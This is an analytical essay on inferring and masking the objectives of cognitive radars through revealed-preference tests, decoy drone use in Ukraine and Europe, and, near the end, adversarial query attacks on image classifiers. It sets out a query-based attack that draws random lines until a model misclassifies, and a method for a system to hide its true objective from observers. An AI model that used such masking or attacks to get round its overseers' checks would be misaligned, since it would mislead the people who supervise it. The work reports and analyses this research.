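Label-only attacks work well against a classifier partly because it gives the same answer to the same input every time. A cognitive radar behaves less consistently because it automatically changes its signal or beam in response to what it observes. It might shorten its pulses when a drone starts to weave, or point its beam more often at one of three drones. An enemy could record these reactions, but only for maneuvers it had already tried. If the enemy knew what the radar's software was set to maximize, it could calculate the reaction to a new maneuver in advance.

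In *Identifying Cognitive Radars*, Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2020) asked whether an outsider could infer what an adaptive radar is optimizing. A drone maneuvers in a chosen way (the probe), and a receiver records how the radar changes its signal (the response). After many such pairs, the prober tests whether the radar's choices are consistent with maximizing some quantity within a limit, and if so, which quantity. Economists call such a quantity a utility function, which scores every option and gives the best one the highest score. Computer scientists call working backward from behavior to an objective "inverse reinforcement learning". The paper lists the US Air Force and Army among its funders.

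These papers assume that every cognitive radar maximizes a utility function. That assumption may be too narrow, and *Adversarial Radar Inference* (2020) leaves open whether a cognitive radar can be useful without maximizing one.

### A radar as a shopper

Economists face a similar problem when they know what a shopper bought and at what prices, but not the shopper's tastes. If the shopper buys basket A when basket B would have cost less, the shopper must prefer A. If the shopper later buys B when A would have cost less, no fixed set of tastes can explain both purchases. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a set of purchases contains no contradictions of this kind, including longer loops through several baskets, some utility function explains them all.

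To apply this to radar, Krishnamurthy and colleagues treat the drone's maneuvers as prices and the radar's accuracy as the goods. A radar tracking one drone has to balance accuracy in distance against accuracy in speed. With one common pulse shape, doubling the pulse length quadruples the variance of the distance error and cuts the variance of the speed error to a quarter. The probe α lists how erratically the drone's distance and speed change, and the response β lists how precisely the radar measures each. When the radar tracks several drones, α is instead how precisely it can already predict each drone's movements, and β is the fraction of its time it spends on each.

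The response has to stay within a budget, α·β ≤ 1, where α·β means α(1)β(1) + α(2)β(2) + .... Krishnamurthy and colleagues justify this limit by assuming that the radar uses only the effort needed to track the drone to a preset precision.

Afriat's test takes all the probes α_t and responses β_t together. The behavior is consistent with a utility function if there are numbers u_t and λ_t > 0 such that

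u_s − u_t − λ_t α_t·(β_s − β_t) ≤ 0

for all s and t. Here u_t is the score of response t, and λ_t is roughly how much a slightly larger budget would have raised that score. The term α_t·(β_s − β_t) is the extra cost of response s at the time of probe t. If s would have cost less than the response the radar actually chose, the inequality requires s to have a lower score.

Suppose the prober uses the probes α₁ = (1, 2) and α₂ = (2, 1), and the radar responds with (0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8). Each response uses the whole budget of 1 but would use 1.7 under the other probe. Neither response was therefore available under the other probe, so the radar's choices do not conflict. With u₁ = u₂ = 0 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the left side of both inequalities is −0.7, so the radar passes the test.

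Now suppose the responses are (0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2). Each again costs 1, but would have cost only 0.8 under the other probe. The radar therefore turned down (0.4, 0.2) when it was affordable with room to spare, and later did the same with (0.2, 0.4). The two inequalities become

u₂ − u₁ + 0.2λ₁ ≤ 0

u₁ − u₂ + 0.2λ₂ ≤ 0

Adding them gives 0.2(λ₁ + λ₂) ≤ 0, which is impossible because both λs are positive. No utility function can explain this radar.

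Passing a test this short means little, because a radar that picked its responses at random along the two budget lines would pass eight times out of nine. The drone also has to become more erratic in one respect and less erratic in another between the two probes. If it became more erratic in every respect, the two responses could never conflict.

Even a long test cannot show that a radar actually calculates a utility function. A radar that never changed its response would pass, because every β_s − β_t would be zero. A radar with a hand-written rule to split its budget evenly between two accuracies would also pass, because that rule gives exactly the responses that maximize the product of the two accuracies. This may not matter for predicting behavior, since the prober can use the utility function whether or not the radar does.

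### Fifty clean probes and twenty noisy ones

In their simplest simulations, Krishnamurthy and colleagues sent 50 random probes to a radar that had to balance two accuracies, and measured every response without error. They programmed the radar to maximize the product of the accuracies, then their sum, then a weighted product. It passed Afriat's test each time, while a radar that responded at random failed with high probability. The reconstructed functions also had sensible shapes. For example, the radar that maximized the sum put as much effort as it could into whichever accuracy was easier to improve, and the reconstructed function correctly showed the two accuracies as interchangeable.

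Measurement errors make the test much harder, because they can create a contradiction where none exists. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore calculate the smallest allowance, Φ, that would let the recorded responses pass:

u_s − u_t − λ_t α_t·(β_s − β_t) ≤ λ_t Φ

They then simulate the noise many times to see how often it could account for an allowance that large. If the answer is less than 5% of the time, they conclude that the radar is not maximizing anything. This limits the chance of wrongly dismissing a radar that really does optimize to 5%. (The paper's abstract promises a limit on the opposite error, but the theorem gives this one.)

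In the failing example, Φ is 0.2. If each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, noise could produce a contradiction that large about half the time, so the prober could not rule out that the radar is optimizing. The standard deviation would have to fall to about 0.03 before the same two responses counted as evidence that it is not.

The main noisy simulation had a radar dividing its time among three drones over 20 periods, with errors of 0.1 in each measured share. When the probes were random, the test accepted a radar with random priorities as cognitive essentially every time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues then adjusted the probes with a search program, and after 200 rounds the test wrongly accepted such a radar only about 20% of the time. At that rate, if half the radars a prober met were cognitive, about 83% of those that passed would be cognitive.

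The search would be hard to carry out against an enemy. Each round compares two variations of the probes, and the simulation ran 100 trials of 20 periods for each variation, for a total of about 800,000 periods over the whole search. A drone could not carry out that many, so the prober would have to choose its probes using a simulated radar and hope that the real one behaved similarly.

The radar with random priorities was also an odd choice for comparison. It maximized a utility function in every period, but the function's weights changed at random between periods. The test is meant to reject such a radar, so it might also reject a useful radar whose priorities changed for good reasons, such as a drone getting closer to a city.

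### Predicting a response to a new maneuver

Afriat's test never identifies a single utility function. Doubling every score leaves the radar's choices unchanged, and many functions with quite different shapes may fit the same responses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025), a monograph on these methods, explains how to predict the radar's response to a new probe anyway. The prober considers every response that would use up the budget and rules out those that would contradict the earlier ones.

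With the two responses that passed, (0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8), suppose the new probe is (1.1, 1.1). The budget alone allows the first accuracy to be anywhere from 0 to 0.91. Both earlier responses would now use 0.99 of the radar's budget of 1, so any other response it chooses must score higher on its objective. That response must therefore have been over budget under both earlier probes, which limits the first accuracy to between about 0.09 and 0.82. The two probes have ruled out only a fifth of the original range. More probes would narrow it further, but Krishnamurthy's method gives the prober no reason to favor one response within the remaining range. To make a single prediction, the prober can pick one function from the middle of the set that fits the responses, but this adds no evidence.

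Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that predicting a radar's behavior could help an enemy jam or deceive it, though they did not simulate an attack. In the simulation with adjusted probes, the cognitive radar always spent 20%, 30% and 50% of its budget on the three drones. If one drone flew so erratically that the radar could predict its movements only half as precisely, each second of tracking it would use half as much of the budget, and the radar would track it for twice as long. A prober who had learned this could use a weaving decoy to attract the beam. In the model, the other two drones would get as much attention as before, because the budget limits precision rather than time. A real radar has limited time, so the decoy would presumably draw the beam away from them.

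The monograph also extends the test to several radars that may be working together. A target intercepts the total power they direct at it and can attribute at least part of that power to each radar. The test checks whether the radars are jointly maximizing a weighted sum of their separate utility functions. This extension could be useful against a networked defense, but Krishnamurthy describes the setup without reporting results for radars.

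### Choosing worse responses on purpose

A radar's designers can use the same mathematics to hide its objective. In *How Can a Cognitive Radar Mask Its Cognition?* (2021), Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry had the radar choose responses slightly worse than its best. Berry works for the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, which partly funded the project. The method is meant for a radar that has to keep tracking while the enemy watches, unlike emission control and reserve modes, which hide a capability by not using it.

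The method exploits the fact that Afriat's test gives the prober a set of utility functions that fit the radar's responses, rather than a single one. If the radar responds as well as it can, its true function lies well inside that set, where the prober is likely to look. The radar's software measures how far the true function is from the edge of the set, then searches for the change in responses that would bring it closer with the least loss of performance. At the edge, the true function barely fits the responses, so it looks like a poor guess to the prober.

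Suppose, for example, that the radar maximizes the product of its two accuracies. Its best responses to the probes (1, 2) and (2, 1) are (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.5), and the product is 0.125 each time. To mask this objective, it could respond to both probes with (1/3, 1/3), which lowers the product to 0.111, a loss of 11%. A radar that maximized the lower of its two accuracies would give the same responses. A prober who inferred that objective would expect (0.4, 0.4) in response to a new probe of (0.5, 2), but if the radar then stopped masking, it would respond with (1, 0.25).

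Pattanayak and colleagues tested their method in simulations with 50 probes and perfect measurements. The radar's loss grew as it hid its objective more thoroughly. They call this loss small and plot it as a curve, but don't give a percentage. For the same degree of masking, a radar that maximized the sum of its squared accuracies had to change its responses only about a tenth as much as one that maximized the plain sum. *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2022), by the same team, used four accuracies instead of two and found a similar gap between squares and square roots. Masking may therefore require much larger changes from some radars than from others, depending on what each one optimizes.

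A different method is needed when the prober's measurements are noisy, and the group introduced one in *Meta-Cognition* (2022). The radar balances its own loss against the prober's chance of making a mistake. In the simulations, that chance rose with a larger loss to the radar. When all the weight was on confusing the prober, the radar gave the same response to every probe.

Pattanayak and colleagues calculate the chance that the radar's true utility function fails to fit the noisy data, though they describe this error as classifying a cognitive radar as non-cognitive. The prober's test accepts the radar if any utility function fits, so it could reject the true one and still conclude, correctly, that the radar is consistent with optimizing something. Even a radar that always gave the same response would usually pass, because some function would fit. Masking seems to hide a radar's objective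 better than it hides the fact that the radar is optimizing.

It also requires the radar to have a good deal of information about the prober. The software chooses all 50 responses together after receiving the whole batch of probes, but a radar tracking a real drone has to respond to each maneuver as it happens. The noisy version also requires the typical size of the prober's measurement errors. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) relaxes a related assumption by calculating how much data the radar needs when it has only noisy estimates of the part of its objective that the prober controls.

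The method relies on the prober not suspecting the masking. A prober who knew about it could look near the edge of the set, where the method puts the true function. Pattanayak and colleagues leave this case for future work and note that treating it as a game between the two sides may not give a single stable solution.

### What the prober has to know already

Krishnamurthy et al. and Pattanayak et al. tested their methods only on simulated radars that behaved as the theory requires.

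The prober has to measure the radar's response, which is more realistic when the radar is dividing its time among several drones than when it is adjusting its pulses. In the first case, each drone can carry a receiver and estimate how much of the time the beam is pointing at it. In the second, the response is the accuracy of the radar's measurements. The prober can record the length and frequency of a pulse, but the accuracy also depends on the sensitivity of the radar's receiver, which the prober cannot learn from intercepted signals, just as the CIA could not in the 1960s.

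The radar's measurement of the probe also has to match what the prober intended. Krishnamurthy and colleagues can handle errors in either the prober's measurements or the radar's, but they could not analyze the test when both occur, as they would in the field. Each probe is a pattern of movement that has to continue long enough for the radar's tracking error to settle. The drone then has to switch to another pattern, perhaps 50 times.

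The test also assumes that the prober knows what limits the radar. The prober does not need to know the size of the radar's budget, but it does need to know how the budget depends on the maneuvers. Krishnamurthy and colleagues offer two versions. In one, the radar gets as much accuracy as it can within a limit. In the other, it uses as little effort as it can while keeping its tracking error below a limit, and the prober needs to know that limit and the radar's mathematical model for tracking. Pattanayak and colleagues show that the test also works in reverse, so a prober who knows the objective can infer the limit. A prober who knows neither cannot run the test in either direction, and a government would try to keep both secret.

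Finally, the objective must stay the same throughout the test. Switching the radar from searching to guiding a missile would presumably change it, and a software update might too. Krishnamurthy's monograph includes methods that follow a changing objective, but they require the prober to see the noisy calculations the radar uses to improve its own settings, and it is hard to see how an outsider would intercept those.

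More recent work also looks at how to infer a radar's estimate of its target. *Inverse Stochastic Filtering for Inverse Cognition in Counter-adversarial systems* (2026) concerns inverse filters, which estimate an adversary's own estimate from its actions. A radar uses an ordinary filter to estimate where a drone is, and the drone's owner uses an inverse filter to infer that estimate. The paper treats this as the step after detecting a cognitive adversary, when the defender needs to guard against the adversary's next actions. It also cites earlier research on designing interference that forces a radar to change its signal, and on choosing target movements that make detection less likely. The drone's owner knows where the drone really is and can compare that with the radar's behavior, an advantage it lacks in Afriat's test.

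## Decoys and drone incursions in Ukraine and Europe, 2022–2026

The decoy drones that Russia flies into Ukraine are much cruder than the prober in those simulations, which probes a radar with fifty chosen maneuvers and measures every response. Most of the drones seem to follow a route set before launch, and many crash in fields. But Russia has launched many thousands of them, and air-defense crews can seldom risk ignoring one. Ukrainian officials believe Russia uses some of them to locate those crews.

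According to *Operation False Target*, a November 2024 Associated Press investigation, Russia's plan to use decoy drones dates from late 2022. Russia had agreed that year to buy the Shahed-136, an Iranian attack drone that usually carries 50 kilograms of explosives, and later built its own version, the Geran-2. A person familiar with Russian drone production told the agency that Ukrainian crews were not supposed to know whether an approaching drone was armed or "essentially a foam toy".

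### Foam, plywood and a radar lens

Russia often uses a decoy drone called the Gerbera. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, examined downed Gerberas and found plywood, foam and imported electronics, including an antenna that resists jamming. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia uses cheap decoy drones to overload Ukraine's air defense* reports that HUR traced the design to a Chinese maker of model aircraft and put the cost at a tenth of a Shahed's. If a Shahed costs $50,000, as the Associated Press estimates, a Gerbera costs about $5,000. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) gives a price below $10,000.

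The Parodiya is made of wood. It is much smaller than a Shahed and carries no warhead (Romanenko, 2024, *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine says Russia deploys decoy drones with foreign-made details*).

Both drones can look much larger on radar because they carry a Luneburg lens. This is a layered ball that focuses a radar wave onto a reflector at its back and returns it the way it came. The radar cross-section of an ideal lens is

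σ = 4π³ × a⁴ / λ²

where a is the radius of the lens and λ is the radar's wavelength. At a wavelength of 3 centimeters, a lens 20 centimeters across has a cross-section of nearly 14 square meters. A plain metal ball of the same size, like those the CIA planned to float over Havana, has one more than 400 times smaller. This helps explain a claim in Euromaidan Press' *Why Russian Shahed explosive drones increasingly evade Ukrainian air defenses*, a summary of research by the Ukrainian outlet Texty, that radars have mistaken a Parodiya for an Il-76, a large transport plane.

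By the same formula, the lens has a cross-section of only about 1.2 square meters at a wavelength of 10 centimeters, so a defender could in principle detect the decoy by comparing its echoes at two wavelengths. Ukrainian crews could not make this comparison in 2024. Colonel Yurii Ihnat, the Air Force's spokesman, told the Associated Press that each drone was "just a point on the radar" with a speed, a direction and an altitude.

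Some decoys also carry cameras and equipment for transmitting images. The Associated Press describes one with a live video feed and reports that engineers at the main Russian factory had tried Ukrainian SIM cards, Starlink satellite terminals and fiber-optic cable on their drones. In October 2025, the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) reported that Russia was fitting Gerberas with cameras and radio modems.

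The difference between a decoy and a weapon has since become less clear. HUR noted in 2024 that a Gerbera could carry explosives. *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026) reports that in November 2026 HUR described a larger model, the Gerbera-2, with a 25-kilogram warhead and a range of 1,200 kilometers. A crew that recognized a Gerbera and let it pass would now be taking a serious risk.

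### How many of the drones are decoys

HUR estimated that decoys made up about half of the more than 2,000 drones Russia launched in October 2024. The Associated Press's sources put the share above half. The Ukrainian Air Force counted 187 drones on the night of May 6–7, 2025, and 64 of them (34%) were decoys that disappeared from radar without causing damage. Maurin repeated the 50% figure in October 2026, but he links to a report in which Ihnat gives 40%.

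Two official totals for October 2026 allow a rough estimate of the number of decoys. Ihnat counted more than 4,000 jet-powered drones and 4,740 with propellers. The General Staff counted only Shahed types, 6,473 of them, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). It also reported shooting down 66% of the jet-powered Shaheds, 89% of the ordinary ones and 4,859 altogether, which implies that about 3,900 of the 6,473 had jets. That is close to Ihnat's number, so the two counts differ mainly in propeller drones. The difference is about 2,300 drones, or a quarter of Ihnat's total. Most were presumably Gerberas and Parodiyas, though some may have been armed.

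The figures for November are less helpful because the General Staff's count of more than 1,900 drones from November 22 to 28 combined Shaheds, Gerberas and Parodiyas, according to *На этой неделе ПВО обезвредила 83% дронов РФ, которые атаковали Украину* (Центр журналистских расследований, 2026). Owl Insight counted 6,421 Russian drones during the month, about 44% of them jet-powered, in its newsletter tracking the night attacks, *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026). If half of the total had still been propeller-driven decoys, only about 6% would have been ordinary Shaheds, which is hard to believe. The share of decoys has probably fallen since 2024, mainly because Russia has added so many jet-powered drones.

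All these estimates depend on Ukrainian counts, which crews can't make while the drones are in the air. One sharpshooter told the Associated Press that he learned what he had hit only after it came down, and that one drone he shot down was full of rags and foam. The Air Force may also be classifying some drones by what happened to them. A drone that disappears without causing damage looks like a decoy, but it could be a Shahed that jamming sent off course.

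Production figures differ too widely to settle the matter. The source in the Russian industry told Associated Press that the factory made about 40 decoys and 10 armed drones a day, which would make decoys 80% of its output. Five months later CEPA (2025), a Washington research institute, put the factory's output at about 300 combat drones a day. Production may have grown very quickly, or one of the figures may be wrong.

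### Wasting ammunition, distracting crews and finding them

Making Ukraine waste ammunition is the best-supported explanation for Russia's use of decoys, partly because Russians have said so. In October 2024 the Russian newspaper Izvestia wrote that decoys were meant to weaken the enemy this way before the armed Shaheds arrived. Texty found that Ukrainian gunners sometimes fired 30 to 40 programmable shells at a single drone without hitting it. At $9,000 a shell, those misses cost up to $360,000, enough to buy about 70 Gerberas.

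Ukraine has since turned to small interceptor drones, which are cheaper. Maurin gives the price of one model, the Sting, as $2,500. If one Sting brings down one $5,000 Gerbera, Russia loses more money than Ukraine. But a crew can chase only so many drones at once, so a decoy that costs more than its interceptor can still keep the crew busy while a Shahed flies past.

The best evidence of deliberate distraction is the route that dozens of Parodiya decoys flew on May 2, 2026. Konyk reports in *Russia uses Parodiya decoy drones again during attack on Kyiv Oblast* that, after a pause of several months, the drones circled over Ukraine during an attack on the Kyiv region. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defense minister, published a map of the route. A drone meant only to use up a missile could fly straight at a city, but circling occupies air defense crews for longer. It also keeps their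 radars transmitting, which would help anyone listening from across the border, though Beskrestnov mentioned only distraction.

The claim that decoys map Ukraine's defenses is based mainly on Ukrainian official statements and recovered cameras. HUR said in 2024 that Gerberas could look for air defense positions and record where other drones hit. ISW reported that a Ukrainian commander near Pokrovsk, in the east, said Russian forces were using modified Gerberas for reconnaissance because they cost less than purpose-built drones. Samuel Bendett, an American specialist on Russian drones, told CEPA that decoys force defenders to shoot, which lets Russia find air defense units to avoid or attack. His inference is reasonable, but he did not cite a case in which this happened.

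A recovered camera shows that a drone could film, but not whether anyone used the footage to plan a raid. The Gerbera-2 has a rear-facing camera to spot approaching interceptors, and an earlier reconnaissance Gerbera that Ukrainian forces brought down had two cameras for the same purpose. These cameras probably help the drone survive more than they help Russia map air defenses.

A decoy with no camera can still help locate air defenses if it reports its position until it is lost. If a gun team that can hit drones up to 2 kilometers away shoots down a decoy, the team must be within a circle of about 13 square kilometers around the last reported position. A missile battery with a range of 40 kilometers could be anywhere in about 5,000 square kilometers. The method is therefore much better at finding guns than missiles, but a gun team can drive away within minutes. Jamming or a faulty engine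 could also end the signal just as suddenly, so losing the signal does not prove that the decoy was shot down.

### From a lost decoy to a new route

In a full cycle of learning, a Ukrainian crew would fire at a decoy, which would transmit the crew's position. Russian planners would then route the next raid around that position, and Ukraine would move the crew. Public sources describe each step, but no single case that includes them all.

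In May 2025 Texty reported that Russian Shaheds had begun flying at 1.5 to 2 kilometers, too high for most of the mobile gun teams that had been shooting them down. The drones came from several directions, in corridors 60 to 70 kilometers wide. The change may have started earlier, since the sharpshooter who spoke to the Associated Press in 2024 already put many drones at 2 to 3 kilometers.

Russia could have learned this without decoys. Its planners know roughly how high a machine gun can reach, and they can tell where defenses are strong from the loss of armed drones just as well as from the loss of unarmed ones. Russia had more than 100 drones in the air on many nights, so it could have found better routes just by recording its losses.

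Ukraine also adapted. Helicopter crews began hunting drones in pairs, one finding the drone with a heat-sensing camera and the other shooting it down, but they had to stay out of reach of Russian missiles near the front. In 2026 interceptor drones took over much of this work. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptor flights rose by nearly 55% from February to March, and that by May interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones. Russia then turned to jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July.

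These jets outrun the interceptors. Some reach 600 kilometers per hour, and Ukrainian leaders had failed to anticipate them, according to Harasym and colleagues. Russia needed to know that Ukraine was using many slow interceptors, which was no secret, but not where each crew was.

Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine’s sky has two kinds of threats now*, reported in November that the mobile teams and the interceptors still caught most slow drones. Ukraine reported shooting down 89% of ordinary Shaheds in October, though Russia should have been able to steer slow drones around the teams if it had a reliable map of them. Either the mapping has been less useful than Ukrainian officials fear, or the teams move often enough to make it outdated.

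### Ukrainian decoys and Russian mannequins

Ukraine uses decoys for much the same reasons. A commander in its 14th Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Regiment, which attacks targets deep inside Russia, told CEPA that his unit sends decoys first across the front line, where Russian defenses are thickest. "We use the decoys to make a corridor for ourselves," he said. A strike drone costs about $200,000, while some decoys cost only a few thousand dollars.

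In Euromaidan Press' *Russians discover Ukraine uses decoy drones, just like them*, two Ukrainian military sources confirmed that Ukraine uses decoys to make Russian crews fire, then flies armed drones past while the crews reload. Israel waited for a similar moment over the Bekaa Valley in 1982. Neither source claimed that Ukraine studies the response to one raid to plan the next.

In October 2026, Russia reported shooting down 373 drones in one night over 13 regions and the Black Sea. A Russian Telegram channel then suggested that Ukraine was looking for air defense positions and convenient flight corridors. Its main reason was that the strikes seemed to have no particular target. Life.ru, an outlet with Russian government funding, repeated the suggestion in *Налёт «пустышками»?* (2026). But a raid can also look aimless because it failed, and pro-Russian writers may prefer to call such a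 raid a test. The channel also said that the drones flew along familiar routes, which makes it less likely that Ukraine was looking for new ones.

Russia has begun to set out false targets of its own. In November 2026 a Telegram channel published pictures of mannequins in military gear, posed as mobile anti-drone teams at roadside positions in occupied Ukraine. Analysts quoted in Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) thought they were probably meant to fool drones that use AI to choose targets. They might also fool a person watching a video feed. Ukrainian drone crews had attacked real teams on the roads between Donetsk and Crimea in May, so Russia had good reason to try to divert their attacks.

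A mannequin can make the enemy waste an attack drone. But mannequins, like dummy batteries that never transmit, fool an enemy who is probing for real positions only while the real teams stay quiet too. If a Ukrainian unit flew a cheap drone past six suspected positions and drew fire from two, it would know that at least those two were real.

### A call for help from a trench

Infantry can probe in a similar way without drones. On the night of January 5, 2025, Édouard Maurin was in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk. His unit was due to occupy a trench at the nearby village of Kotlyne the next day, but nobody knew whether Ukrainian or Russian soldiers held it. Maurin knew the Russians were listening to the radio, so he pretended to be in the trench and called for help.

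Two minutes later, a Ukrainian drone showed two people leaving a bunker with a third, who was unarmed. They began to check the trench. Maurin concluded that the Russians had heard the call and sent the two soldiers holding the position to investigate, apparently with a prisoner. The call worked as a feint without anyone moving or attacking. It revealed that the Russians held the trench and were acting on intercepted calls.

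The timing makes coincidence unlikely. If the soldiers normally came out once every two hours, the chance of their coming out within two minutes of the call was about 1 in 60. The drone gave Maurin a clearer view of the response than most people who probe air defenses can hope for. He also needed to learn only one thing, and it had to stay true only until the next morning.

This is Maurin's own account, published nearly two years later. He now runs Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in showing that deception works. But he distinguishes what he saw, which was people reacting to a false call, from the effect of decoys on automated systems, which he says he is proposing and has not observed.

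### The drones over Poland

On the night of September 9–10, 2025, Russian drones entered Poland in numbers NATO had not seen before. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) counted at least 19, according to *ISW* (Euromaidan Press, 2025). *Russia's UAV Campaign Over Europe* (Edwards, Fox O'Loughlin and Bearn, 2026), a report for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), gives a figure of up to 24. Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s took off with an Italian radar surveillance plane, and allied forces shot down some of the drones.

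Edwards and colleagues compare the flights to "reconnaissance by battle", a Soviet and Russian practice in which troops attack a position mainly to make the defenders reveal their weapons and reserves. That night, Russia could see how quickly fighters arrived and which countries sent them. Several Gerberas flew toward Rzeszów-Jasionka airport in southeastern Poland, which would have let Russia test the airport's defenses.

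Some of the recovered drones reportedly carried Polish and Lithuanian SIM cards, which could have kept them in contact over Poland. The cards are only limited evidence that Russia planned the flights, because Russian engineers were already using roaming SIM cards on drones bound for Ukraine.

The drones may instead have gone astray. Ukraine jams satellite navigation, and decoys have come down by accident in other countries, including two in Moldova on one day in November 2024. ACLED, a research group that records political violence, describes drones in Eastern Europe as spillover from the war and as "veering off course". Edwards and colleagues accept that some drones drifted to NATO's eastern border, but say others may have been sent across it deliberately. It is hard to explain nineteen or more drones in one night as separate navigation errors, but jamming in one area could have affected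 a whole group.

### What a flight can reveal when nobody fires

The rest of the IISS report concerns flights far from Ukraine. Edwards and colleagues collected 144 reported drone sightings in 12 NATO countries and Ireland from August 2024 to February 2026, leaving out those they traced to hobbyists or the war. Germany had 58, Belgium 25 and Denmark 16. Military sites accounted for about 48% of the sightings. The monthly average rose from four to 22.5 in the last four months of 2025.

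None of the drones over air bases or airports was shot down or intercepted, according to European Pravda's *Russia steps up surveillance of European military and nuclear sites* (2026). The operator could still learn a good deal from such a flight. If fighters take off or an airport closes, the operator knows the drone was noticed and can time the reaction. If nothing happens, the lack of response is hard to interpret, as it is in any other probe. A receiver on the drone or on a nearby ship might also record signals from a radar or jammer.

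The clearest reported example of drone operators learning from a probe comes from Kleine-Brogel, a Belgian air base that stores American nuclear bombs. Defense Minister Theo Francken said that in early November 2025, small drones tested the radio frequencies that Belgian security services were using. Larger drones then flew in, he said, and the base's jammers failed because the operators had adapted to their frequencies. If Francken was right, the operators probed the defenses, learned from the result and changed their second attempt. But the public evidence is his statement, and jammers can fail for simpler reasons. For example, a drone that flies itself along a stored route may have no radio link to jam. Jammers had also failed near the British air base at Lakenheath a year earlier.

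Defenders also reveal their rules for opening fire when they choose not to shoot. A few days after the incursion into Poland, a Russian attack drone spent nearly 50 minutes over Romania while two F-16s followed it. A new law allowed the pilots to shoot it down, and the defense minister said they came very close to doing so, but they held back because debris might have hurt people on the ground. In December 2025, an Irish warship off Dublin did not fire at four drones because its guns would have been pointing toward the coast. An attacker could conclude that defenders are least likely to shoot at a drone when it is over or in front of a town.

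It could have learned much of this from newspapers, since ministers explained their decisions in public and German law already allowed the armed forces to shoot down drones only over military sites. A flight is most useful where practice differs from stated policy. After the September incursion, the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, said Poland would shoot down anything that violated its airspace and flew over the country. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Drone Enters NATO Airspace* reports that when a Russian drone briefly entered Poland in November 2026 before returning to Ukraine, commanders did not shoot it down, despite Tusk's statement, because they were concerned for civilians.

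Since the flights, Germany has given its police explicit authority to shoot drones down, and Lithuania has authorized its forces to do so in peacetime. Poland and Romania received interceptor drones in November 2025.

### Who calls the flights a test

Edwards and colleagues judge it highly likely that the Kremlin ran a drone campaign over Europe, partly to test reaction times and decision-making. They have only medium confidence that the Kremlin directed it centrally, since rival Russian intelligence services could have acted separately. ISW described the incursion into Poland as part of "Phase 0", its term for Russia's preparation for a possible war with NATO. Francken said the flights over Kleine-Brogel resembled a spy operation. Denmark's defense minister blamed an unnamed "professional actor" for the flights over his country.

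In February 2026 Swedish forces jammed a drone near the French aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle at Malmö, and the Swedish military assessed that the drone came from a Russian intelligence ship. Edwards and colleagues report this incident, which looks like an exception to their statement that no European government has publicly attributed a sighting to Russia. The incident is the best evidence that Russia has launched drones from ships near NATO forces. The evidence for other ships is mostly that they were within a few hundred kilometers of a sighting, on coasts where Russian-linked ships pass constantly.

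It is also unclear how many of the sightings were drones. The Dutch news outlets Trouw and Dronewatch examined 61 sightings from the autumn of 2025 and found no confirmation of a hostile or illegal drone in 55 of them. In June 2026 a Danish military review found that reports from Danish forces ranged from confirmed drones to probable airliners. Some incidents have firmer support. Police on the scene, for example, confirmed a flight of up to 20 drones over the Danish port of Køge in January 2025.

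Edwards and colleagues reply that Europe's sensors detect small drones so poorly that most real flights would go unconfirmed. That is fair, but most false reports would go unconfirmed too, so the lack of confirmation supports neither side. They also suggest that Russia wants this confusion. If so, even a false sighting would help Russia, but without a real drone to provoke a response, Russian planners would learn nothing about radars or reaction times.

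Russian-aligned information networks deny that Russia was involved. According to the IISS report, they have blamed Ukrainian provocation or accused European governments of inventing the crisis. When Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, chair of NATO's Military Committee, suggested in late 2025 that a preemptive strike on the infrastructure behind such operations could count as defense, Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova called his remarks "extremely irresponsible".

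## Whether battlefield probing amounts to query access to military AI, 2018–2026

Public accounts of the decoy flights over Ukraine and Europe describe radars, gun crews and jammers, but rarely a trained model. If a trained model does help decide whether a radar blip justifies firing a missile, an enemy who sends decoys past it and watches what happens gets something weaker than a laboratory attacker's query access. Researchers disagree about how much weaker.

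### How much an enemy is likely to know

The main skeptics are Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the RAND research institute. They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects from AI pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, because an enemy would need to know a lot about the model and simpler tricks are often cheaper and more effective. In support, they cite Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), who found in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that many published attacks did not resemble anything a real attacker would do.

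Gilmer and colleagues mainly objected that nearly all the papers they reviewed required the attacker to start with a given image and change it only slightly. They could not find a real case in which the change had to be invisible. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. They were more tentative about what attackers know. They thought it might be unrealistic to assume that someone trying to get banned pictures past a social network's filter has the model and its training data. Limited query access seemed more reasonable to them, because the network might ban the attacker after one bad upload.

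Their argument therefore supports the skeptics on how little an attacker would know, but weakens their case that an attack would be difficult, because an attacker who may make large, obvious changes has an easier job. Gilmer and colleagues showed this on the digit-recognition model that was then best defended against small changes. They drew a line at a random angle across each picture, which left the digit readable to a person, and repeated this until the model made a mistake. The attack took a median of six queries and required no knowledge of the model. However, the attacker saw every answer immediately and without error, which a military prober would not.

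### RAND's tests of secrecy

Zhang and colleagues imagined American forces using AI to search for a valuable enemy vehicle in camera images, radar images and intercepted communications. To find out how much secrecy would protect such a system, they trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories. It labeled 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. They then tested attackers with five levels of knowledge about the classifier. The attacker with full knowledge worked directly on the model, while the others trained a surrogate and never queried the target.

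| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
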